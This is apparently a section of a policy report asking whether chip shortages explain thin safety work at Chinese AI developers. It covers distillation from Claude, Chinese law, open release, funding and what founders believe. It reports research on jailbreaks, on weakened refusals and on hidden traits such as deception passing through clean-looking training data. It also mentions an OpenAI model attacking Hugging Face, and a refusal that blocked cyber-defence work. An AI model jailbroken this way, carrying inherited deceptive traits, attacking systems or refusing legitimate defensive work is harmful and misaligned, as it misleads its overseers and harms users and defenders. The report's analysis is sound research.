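The team is considering two projects. One is a realistic hacking test like Zero Energy, which AISI and SpecterOps built in five months. If five people worked full-time for those 22 weeks, Zero Energy took 110 person-weeks. The other is the comparison of four training methods described earlier, which would take three researchers 16 weeks under the table's assumptions.

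| | Person-weeks | Chip-weeks | What the team lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available to the team | 104 | 5,200 | |
| Building and running a hacking test | 110 | 500 | people |
| Comparing four training methods | 48 | 24,000 | chips |

Doubling the team's chips would not make either project possible. One more employee would add 26 person-weeks, enough for the hacking test, but the training comparison would need almost five times as many chips regardless of staffing. The main constraint is therefore probably people for designing evaluations and finding attacks, and chips for large research experiments.

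A shortage of safety staff can hide a shortage of chips, and vice versa. If nobody at a company wants to compare training methods, its managers can truthfully say they have never refused chips for that work. If managers are known to refuse such requests, researchers may stop proposing experiments, and the company has less reason to hire them.

The most direct evidence of such a link comes from Moonshot. Technicians there told Lingua Sinica that AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their models, because the company had so little compute. They probably thought a company with so few chips wouldn't build anything that dangerous, though they may have meant that they couldn't spare the chips. If the first reading is right, the shortage reduces safety work by making it seem unnecessary, and more chips might lead the company to hire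 safety specialists as its models improved.

These were a few people at one company, and chips may not be the main cause. According to the same account, every lab on the tour, including those with plenty of compute, tended to leave problems for later. Outside China, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which has far more chips than any of the five Chinese developers.

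Scarce compute could also make safety jobs harder to fill. A specialist who wants to run large experiments has a good reason to prefer an American lab, which also pays much more. But a researcher at a Chinese university would probably have access to more chips at a Chinese company, even one that is short of them. None of the visitors reports meeting a specialist who had turned down a job for lack of chips.

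Hiring a few more safety specialists would be cheap compared with buying chips. Ten specialists would cost $2 million a year, assuming $200,000 each. At $2 per chip-hour, the same money would rent about 114 chips for a year, or 0.6% of a 20,000-chip fleet. DeepSeek plans to hire hundreds of people this year, so it can clearly afford ten specialists. If it still has few safety specialists at the end of 2026, it probably couldn't find more or didn't look for them.

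## Distillation and cheaper training: effects on safety

A developer short of both chips and specialists can save work by distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses all five Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models, and says the resulting models gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. If so, the chip shortage could weaken safety indirectly, by pushing developers towards a training method that produces less safe models.

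### How distillation works

1. The developer collects requests, such as programming tasks or maths problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. If it can, it also saves the reasoning that led to each answer.
3. It throws away answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the same text in reply to the same request.

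*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, explains that a company distilling its own model may use the teacher's internal activations or the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, as well as its text. An outsider usually has only the text.

Distillation saves compute because someone else has already done the search for successful answers. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a hard problem dozens of times before it succeeds, and every attempt uses its developer's compute. A student model can instead train directly on the successful answer.

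Epoch AI thinks the evidence weakly suggests that distillation can cut the compute a model needs several-fold, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. The distilled model also has to be fairly large. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, and on AIME, a maths competition, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, close to R1's 79.8%, while the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch adds that a developer would probably still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

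Training on the collected answers takes little compute. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a model of R1's size on all of them once would take about 6 × 37 billion × 100 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²² operations, or 0.6% of the compute used to train R1.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) added Alibaba and Z.ai to the accused companies and gave much larger numbers.

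| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses and account data, which in some cases matched particular researchers or senior staff. The company has a commercial interest in the matter and supports export controls, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. *Stolen Thoughts*, a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions, gives the accusations some independent support. According to The Stack, the paper suggests that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from American models and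 also implicates Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The counts don't show how much of any model came from Claude. Some exchanges produced training examples, but in others Claude graded answers, cleaned up data or helped with engineering. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's.

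That last accusation matters for safety testing because someone testing Kimi through Moonshot's own service might have tested Claude instead. This would have been rare. If each request used 5,000 tokens, the forwarded traffic would come to about 150 million tokens a day, or 0.15% of the 100 billion that White reported.

OpenAI has made similar accusations, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, Just Security reports. In September it said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. That month three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including all five developers, of extracting "billions of tokens" since at least late 2024. The agencies claimed that distillation is "the core" of the companies' strategy, according to Caixin Global (2026).

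China's government rejected the agencies' claims the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations. Fox News received no reply from the three companies accused in February. Anthropic told Fox that those companies' gains were "substantial" but that it couldn't measure them precisely.

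### How much Kimi K3 owes to distillation

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. In July, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that the White House technology official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

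The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built most of K3 from Fable's answers. Moonshot could still have used older Claude models, or used Fable for some late training. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the US claims, and that some highlighted K3's own technical innovations.

Huxiu's analysis *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) describes K3 as a correction of Moonshot's earlier reliance on distillation and reinforcement learning. Moonshot put more compute into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Moonshot wrote in its technical report that it had made quick gains by letting models compute longer before answering, and that these gains had hidden how little it had scaled up pretraining. K3 therefore probably owes less to distillation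 than earlier Kimi models did, though Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges with Moonshot in the three months around K3's release.

After the change of method, FAR.AI's simple jailbreak still worked almost every time on K3.1 Pro, which is based on K3. Distillation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of that weakness.

### The delay to GLM-5.5

American companies have made distillation harder, for example by showing users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said these defences were part of the reason Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says GLM-5.4 can match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times.

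Moonshot has reportedly reacted by distilling from different models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the company, who said that the defences had slowed its work and that the newest Google and Meta models were attractive substitutes. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

If these anonymous accounts are accurate, distillation saved both companies significant work until late 2026. Without it, they would need more chips to make the same progress, just as the November rule on rented chips took effect. Safety experiments would then face more competition for compute.

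### What could pass from teacher to student

Anthropic's claim became firmer during the year. In February it said that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September it said that the safeguards "do not transfer". Neither document includes test results on distilled models' refusals.

Training on Claude's answers can't copy system-level safeguards such as a separate filter. It can copy refusals, because they are part of the text. If the teacher model refuses to help make a poison and the refusal stays in the training data, the student model learns to refuse as well. But a developer that wants a better coding agent mostly collects coding tasks, which contain few refusals, and it may delete any refusals it finds because they don't teach coding.

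Distillation can transfer dangerous abilities. Anthropic says, without giving figures, that its own research found a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

A teacher model's safeguards can limit what a student model learns. Even if the student doesn't learn to refuse requests, it can't learn from answers the teacher never gave. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect hacking solutions from Fable, gave up when Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to models whose safeguards its staff judged weaker.

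### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

The best evidence on real Chinese models concerns those DeepSeek distilled from R1, by training existing models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on about 800,000 R1 samples. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that R1 had a later round of reinforcement learning with a safety grader, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek documented no such reinforcement learning for the distilled models.

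*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares six of these student models with the models DeepSeek started from, testing how well they identify risky content and respond to risky questions. The researchers then gave the student models extra safety training and tested them again.

| Models | Identified risky content correctly | Refused risky questions | Gave harmful answers |
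|---|---|---|---|
| before distillation | 76.2% | 60.7% | 5.6% |
| after distillation | 74.0% | – | less than before |
| after distillation and safety training | 83.1% | 66.9% | 1.6% |

Distillation had a small and mixed effect on safety. The distilled models were slightly worse than the original models at identifying risky content, but they gave fewer harmful answers. With safety training, they did better than the original models on all three measures, so any harm from distillation was repairable.

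These figures are averages over six models of very different sizes. The tests follow Chinese content rules, so the results don't show whether the students would help someone build a bioweapon or resist a skilled attacker. Some of the starting models may also have had little safety training to lose. DeepSeek, for example, made its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student from a specialised maths model.

Distillation can weaken a model's existing safety training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested this by distilling harmless tasks into safety-trained models. Across several model families, the students became better at the tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The format of the training examples affected how much safety the students lost.

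In these experiments, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and used other models to judge the answers. They expect the same problem when a developer trains the whole model, but it could be larger or smaller.

The two results are compatible. Training on answers from R1, which had some safety training, could make a model with weak safeguards slightly safer, while training on thousands of harmless examples could weaken refusals in a model with stronger safeguards. A frontier developer can avoid much of this weakening by doing at least some of its safety training after distillation.

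### Caution, recklessness and hidden traits

Students can also pick up a teacher's general attitude to risk. *Imprinting* (2026) used one teacher that accepted risks of human harm and one that avoided them. Both gave correct answers to ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions, and their students trained on those answers. When the students later had to choose between safety and getting a job done, each leaned towards its teacher's preference. A student can therefore inherit safe behaviour from training data that never mentions safety.

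This makes the choice of teacher important, because Gray Swan found large differences in cheating between American models, even among Google's own. If large-scale distillation passes on attitudes as it did in this experiment, American defences against distillation could make Chinese models less safe by driving developers from well-behaved teachers to worse ones. Nobody has published a test of this on a Chinese flagship model.

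Models can also inherit traits through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats their experiment with three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Ministral8B. The researchers tell a model that it loves owls, then have it continue sequences of numbers or chess moves. They remove any output that hints at owls and use the rest to train a fresh copy of the same model. They train a control copy on outputs from a model without that instruction. Subliminal learning has occurred if the first copy shows a preference for owls and the control doesn't.

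A tendency to deceive might pass from one model to another in the same way as a harmless love of owls, and a developer that read every training example would miss it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data by meaning may not be enough, and cites work in which the effect survived faithful paraphrasing. Researchers in China also study the problem. The Shanghai AI Laboratory supported *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), which proposes a mechanism for the effect and a way to control it.

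Subliminal learning is probably a minor concern when a Chinese developer distils Claude. It appears most reliably when teacher and student come from the same original model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). However, recent work found that it can occur between different models if the requests cover a wide range of subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studied 30 traits, notes that the effect seems brittle and varies a lot from trait to trait.

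The risk of distillation passing on hidden faults may matter more within a single company. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to Huxiu. If it trained GLM-5.3 partly on GLM-5.2's answers, a hidden fault could have passed between them through data that looked clean.

Developers can also use distillation to improve safety. *SafeSteer* (2026) adjusted a teacher until it refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, then distilled its safety features into students built on four different models. The students took on those features without the teacher's habit of refusing harmless requests.

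### Reasoning training

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers train it mostly with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths and code. This training rewards correct solutions, but it doesn't reward safe behaviour unless the developer adds a reward for it. A model that has learned to finish every task might become less likely to refuse one.

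DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a rough comparison because they have the same design and size, but R1 had much more reasoning training. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, using questions based on a Chinese government standard. The researchers work at China Unicom, a state-owned telecom operator.

| Result | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
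| Identified risky content correctly | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| – discrimination | 67.0% | 50.2% |
| – content that violates official values | 92.0% | 64.9% |
| Refused risky questions | 59.8% | 67.6% |
| Gave harmful answers | 0.43% | 0% |

R1 was much worse than V3 at recognising risky content but refused risky questions more often. The difference in harmful answers means little, because the percentages suggest that the test had about 460 questions and that V3 gave harmful answers to two of them.

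DeepSeek's own tests, described earlier, were less favourable to R1, which gave more unsafe answers than V3, especially under jailbreaks. The results may differ because DeepSeek's questions were more openly dangerous than many of China Unicom's, and a model that is careful about political or insulting content can still be easy to trick into explaining a cyberattack.

R1 received safety training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training without safety data, and the two models may differ in other ways. Still, the jailbreak gap between them is large enough to suggest that reasoning training can significantly weaken a model's safety when the accompanying safety training is limited.

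Reasoning can also support safety. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss-20b to recall safety rules and reason about them before answering. In a second stage, OpenAI rewarded answers that a safety-aware judge approved. Alibaba instead distilled reasoning into its small Qwen3-8B from a much larger Qwen model, without putting the small model through the reinforcement learning stages. Alibaba may have trained the larger model carefully for safety, but it relied on distillation to pass that behavior on to the smaller one.

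### Mixture-of-experts models and low-precision weights

Two other techniques reduce the compute or memory a model needs. One is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5%, for each token. In principle this could make safety less reliable, because the router might send an unusual request to experts that learned little about refusing.

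V3 and R1 are both mixture-of-experts models with the same number of parameters, yet one gave unsafe answers to jailbreaks more than twice as often as the other. That gap must come mostly from training rather than from the models' design.

Quantisation means storing a model's parameters as less precise numbers. R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 670 at 8 bits and 335 at 4 bits. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone takes 17 chips at 16 bits, nine at 8 bits or five at 4 bits. This is a big saving for a company short of compute to serve its models.

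Quantisation rounds a model's parameters, which changes each one slightly. This should seldom alter a firm refusal, but it could make the model comply with a request it was only slightly more likely to refuse than to answer. No source cited here measures a Chinese flagship model's refusals before and after quantisation, so the size of this effect is uncertain. A developer can measure it by repeating its safety tests on the compressed version, which takes little compute. But outside hosts often compress open-weight models themselves, and the developer's tests don't cover those versions.

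A developer can evidently use all these methods and still make a model that resists common jailbreaks. OpenAI's gpt-oss combines them. It is a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, and OpenAI released most of its parameters at roughly 4 bits. CAISI's 2025 results suggest that it resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. Epoch describes OpenAI's mini models as distilled from larger ones, and CAISI's results suggest that GPT-5-mini also resisted jailbreaks far better than R1-0528, although a filter may have helped it.

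### What repair costs

American developers routinely distil their own models, as Anthropic acknowledges, and OpenAI invented reasoning models. A model's safety depends mainly on the safety training its developer adds. Reasoning training and distillation on harmless tasks are the two shortcuts with measured safety losses, and developers can add safety training after either one.

R1's safety round gives an idea of the price. Suppose the model writes 16 answers of 5,000 tokens to each of 106,000 prompts. That makes about 8.5 billion tokens. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so the total, leaving out the grader, is:

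8 × 37 billion × 8.5 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ operations

This is 0.06% of the total compute that went into R1. Generating text is inefficient, so if H100s ran at only 4% of their peak speed, the work would take about 17,500 chip-hours, or 104 chip-weeks, and cost $35,000 at $2 an hour. The chip time is a fifth of the allowance for basic safety tests in the earlier budget. A student model with 8 billion parameters would need less than a quarter as much.

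The labour could easily cost more. Labelling the 106,000 prompts by hand, at one minute each, would take 44 working weeks. Alibaba's free Qwen3Guard could do some of the labelling.

A round of safety training like this restores ordinary refusals, but R1 went through one and still failed most jailbreak tests. Making a model resist jailbreaks takes repeated rounds of red-teaming and retraining. Ten rounds of the same size would cost about $350,000 in chip time, which DeepSeek could easily afford, but each round also requires skilled red-teamers and takes days or weeks before a release. The improvement Concordia found in V4 Pro suggests that a developer short of chips can still make these improvements to its flagship model.

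Hidden traits may be harder to repair, because a developer can't train away a fault it hasn't found. To look for one, the developer has to study the model's behaviour and internal workings, and sometimes train comparison models on different data. A shortage of chips is more likely to prevent this repair than any other.

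## Other explanations: law, open release, money and belief

A Chinese developer might do little safety work even if it had all the chips it wanted. The law may not require more, safeguards may look pointless on a model that anyone can download, the company may be short of money, or its leaders may not take the dangers seriously. Each could produce some of the same weak results as a chip shortage, so the most useful evidence is evidence that fits only one explanation.

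### What Chinese law requires before a release

China regulates generative AI more closely than the United States does, but its rules mostly govern what chatbots say. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a service able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard requires testers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones.

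The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets, but it doesn't require any evaluation of dangerous capabilities. The duty applies to the service, not the model, so a company that published a model's parameters but offered no service to the Chinese public would arguably fall outside it.

A company must pass the required tests before it launches, but it can skip a biology evaluation without breaking any rule. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, according to Asia Society's account of the Shanghai conference. They paid fairly little attention to biological and chemical misuse. Developers find the existing rules burdensome, so they are unlikely to volunteer for more. The technical standards increasingly include political requirements, according to a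 July report cited by Human Rights in China (2026).

This explanation, unlike the chip shortage, accounts for why a developer might test a model on political questions but not on questions about pathogens. A thousand questions on either subject take about the same amount of compute, so a lack of chips can't explain the difference, although a lack of biologists to judge the answers could.

State-linked bodies do test for more than the law requires. CAICT, the ministry think tank behind the Chinese industry commitments, released results for 15 models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low and nine medium; the other two were presumably worse. But most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, and a developer has little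 reason to fear a bad rating if customers can't tell whose model received it.

### The governance frameworks and foreign law

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers a wider range of risks than the content rules. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first version in 2024, which Haynes Boone describes as non-binding guidance. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. That version includes loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, and the Carnegie Endowment treats it as a comprehensive statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026.

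Guidance of this kind can list loss of control as a risk without requiring companies to test for it. It can still influence what companies do, because Chinese companies often prepare for draft rules and voluntary standards before anyone enforces them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. Signers promise to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

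Both systems use training compute to decide which models need the most attention. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek's R1, 4 × 10²⁴, is below both thresholds. A chip shortage could therefore reduce a developer's legal duties by keeping its models below these thresholds, even if they are capable enough to be dangerous. The largest models of 2026 may well exceed the EU threshold.

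There is some evidence that laws like these change what companies publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The institute adds that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. xAI still got an F overall in the institute's index, so a legal duty to write a policy doesn't guarantee much safety work.

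Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first safety frameworks in 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect, so something other than law made them start. Law better explains why reluctant companies eventually follow.

European law may already affect DeepSeek. Its V4 model card closely follows the EU's documentation form, and the assessment it bought from Concordia AI uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk" in its title. These are only hints about DeepSeek's motives, but neither has much to do with how many chips the company has.

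Chinese law could soon provide a better test of the scarcity argument. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group is more cautious, noting that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. If Beijing did require dangerous-capability evaluations and all five developers quickly complied without new chips, the scarcity argument would look much weaker.

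### Why open release might discourage safeguards

A system-level filter prevents less misuse the more easily people can get the model elsewhere. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of harmful requests, and 100 people each make one. If they all use the developer's service, the filter blocks 80 requests. If half run a downloaded copy instead, it blocks 40, and if 90 do, it blocks eight. Running the filter takes about the same compute in each case, because it has to screen every ordinary request too.

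Being behind can have a similar effect on testing. A developer whose model is six months behind the best may reason that any danger it poses already exists and that somebody else has probably measured it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American labs' alignment and security work. The Chinese government seems to have reasoned similarly. Lu says that while Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of foundation models as a distant, low priority and thought regulating applications was enough.

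That reasoning was always a bit weak, because the best American models have safeguards. An attacker may get more help from an unguarded model that is six months old than from a newer one that refuses. Defenders made a similar switch this summer, after an OpenAI model attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They used GLM-5.2 because an American closed model had refused requests for help with cyber defence. In Asia Society's report, Kristy Loke describes the episode as a sign that the two countries' interests overlap. It also shows that refusals can hinder defenders, and that an attacker could switch models just as easily.

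The lag also shrank dramatically in 2025, though the top American models stayed a step ahead, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). In June 2026, GLM-5.2 drew attention for matching the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A Chinese developer can therefore no longer assume that American companies tested an equally capable model long ago.

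### Why it might call for more testing

Open release can't be undone. If testers find a dangerous fault in a closed model after launch, its developer can add a filter or withdraw the model, but once the parameters are public, the fault remains in every copy. A cautious developer would therefore test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one.

According to Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company and outside security teams run red-teaming and automated jailbreak tests before it releases a model's weights. The company also says that professional teams independently assess the model's high-risk abilities, and that only verified security researchers and institutions get access to the most sensitive hacking capabilities. The announcement gives no results from these tests. In its 2026 survey reply to the Future of Life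 Institute, Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release, so the outside testing may be new.

The largest safety figure in the announcement is the 2,436 vulnerabilities that GLM-5.2 and the security teams found in other people's software, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Reporting these flaws to the software's makers is useful, but the number is evidence of what the model can do, not of how well its safeguards work.

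Moonshot used the best existing models as its standard when it limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Such a standard restricts a developer little while its models are behind the best ones, and more as they catch up.

If open release were the main cause of weak safeguards, a company's closed models should be better protected than its open-weight ones, regardless of its country or chip supply. The difference should be largest for filters, because open release gives developers a reason to skip them. The argument is harder to extend to safety training. Open release makes refusals trained into the model more valuable, because they come with the download, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss apparently resisted jailbreaks well in CAISI's tests.

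Chip scarcity may still play an indirect part, because it gives companies a reason to release openly. A developer with too few chips to serve the world can reach more users by letting other companies host its model. Stanford HAI traces the rise of Chinese open-weight models to just after the 2022 controls. In Asia Society's report, Graylin judges that companies release openly more for commercial reasons than political ones. Lab leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their models, although Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was considering restrictions.

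### How much money the developers have

Cash and chips are different constraints, although a company can sometimes exchange one for the other. A company with money but few chips can still hire red-teamers, buy labelled data and pay outsiders to test its models. A company with chips but no money can run automated tests overnight but can't hire anyone to invent new attacks.

The gap in revenue is even larger than the gap in compute. Huxiu estimated in August that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai together had annualised revenue of slightly over $2 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than $100 billion. That is a ratio of nearly 50 to 1. The Chinese figure rests partly on market rumour, but doubling it would still leave a ratio of about 25 to 1. Investors have made up part of the difference.

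| Developer | Revenue | New money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | a few hundred million dollars hoped for from businesses in 2026 | about 50 billion yuan in its first outside round |
| Moonshot AI | no separate figure | about $7.5 billion from January to August 2026 |
| Z.ai | 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026 | about 4 billion yuan from its Hong Kong listing, and 15 billion more planned in Shanghai |

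At the start of the year, lack of money was a plausible explanation for weak safety work. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that people from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned in January that the sector was too stretched to rival the American giants. Reuters translates Justin Lin as saying in one sentence that Qwen was "relatively strapped for cash" and that delivery used most of its compute, so he evidently saw the two shortages as connected.

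For DeepSeek, this explanation became much less convincing in the spring. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, personally put around 20 billion yuan into its first funding round, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2026) reports that a state AI investment fund also joined the round. Senior managers told investors that research would come before short-term commercial success.

Z.ai is under more pressure. It spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue, and lost 2.07 billion. It had about 2.3 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025, according to Huxiu. With the 4 billion from its listing, that would cover about a year and a half of losses at the same rate. Its managers therefore have good reason to prefer work that brings in customers. But Z.ai could still afford ten more safety specialists if it wanted them. At $200,000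 a year each, they would cost about 6.7 million yuan per half-year, or 0.3% of its research and development spending.

### Data labelling at DeepSeek

The Low Down published a translation of part of a leaked transcript of Liang's spring meeting with investors. In the transcript, which Liang has not confirmed, he says that high-quality labelled data is too expensive for DeepSeek to buy on an American scale, and that half of its core researchers are now labelling data.

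But when an investor asked whether the new funds would speed this up, Liang said the bottleneck was time. He said DeepSeek already had enough capital to expand as fast as it could, and that the limit on its pace "isn't set by money or cards" (chips). The two answers are hard to reconcile completely. Perhaps DeepSeek can't afford everything American companies buy, but also can't build up its own labelling any faster.

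Safety training needs this sort of data too, and at DeepSeek it would compete for the same skilled people who label data to improve coding or reasoning. If Liang is right, more money or chips would not quickly free them. Liang also described hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, as solvable with better post-training but not a priority. A company could choose to give jailbreaks the same low priority.

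If cash were the main obstacle, safety work that needs people and outside contractors should grow soon after a funding round, even while chips stay scarce. DeepSeek's case fits so far, since it paid Concordia AI to assess a model version released in August, after its first outside funding. But one purchase is weak evidence, and Xi's speech and the European rules, which came at about the same time, could also explain it.

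### What the founders believe

A company's leaders can have chips, money and a legal reason to test, and still do only the minimum if they think the dangers are far-fetched. Their public and private statements are therefore relevant, although they are weak evidence of what the leaders believe or will do.

Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, sounds the most concerned about safety. TechNode (2026) reports that in a July letter to staff, Tang described a plan called "Touch High", which puts research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of short-term sales. The plan has four technical priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, fully self-training models and "extreme safety governance". Tang also singled out research into how models reach their decisions.

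Two of these priorities are in tension. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement* describes self-training as each GLM model learning in environments built by the one before it, with fewer engineers involved over time. The company also says humans must keep judging the risks and that it will invite outside institutions to evaluate its models. Overseeing and evaluating a model that helps train its successor would take far more than a Safety Center with "10+" technical staff, so Tang's staffing decisions over the next year will be better evidence of the company's priorities than the letter.

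Tang's idea of safety also differs from the one common at American labs. The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* describes an internal memo in which Tang argues that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Someone who believes this could care a lot about safety and still see little point in restricting access to a model.

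Liang appears less worried. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours investors spent with him. This is weak evidence by itself, because a founder raising billions has no reason to bring up catastrophe and the investors evidently didn't ask.

The way Liang runs DeepSeek is more informative. Required tasks take up at most half of employees' time, and they can spend the rest on research that interests them, as long as compute is available. Liang told investors that this free exploration needs mostly ideas and very few chips. A DeepSeek researcher who worried about loss of control could therefore probably start a small project on it. Outsiders can't tell how many have done so, but if few have, lack of interest would be a better explanation than lack of chips.

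### What researchers and officials believe

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of an essay Liu published on 13 September. Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as a human specialist within six months to a year, and sees no point in slowing down, because other companies would build the same models anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", Liu writes.

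Liu fears a future in which a few companies control AI, and writes in the essay that Anthropic is the company Liu least wants to have the most advanced AI. Liu sees closed access as part of the danger and cheap, open models as the remedy. Liu doesn't speak for DeepSeek, which by 18 September had neither endorsed the essay nor asked Liu to remove it. The online response was mostly supportive, and some readers dismissed the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as alarmism.

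Zhang thinks Chinese technologists are starting to conclude that the American AI community's real motive is hostility to China. If so, export controls could weaken interest in American ideas about safety even if safety teams lost no chips.

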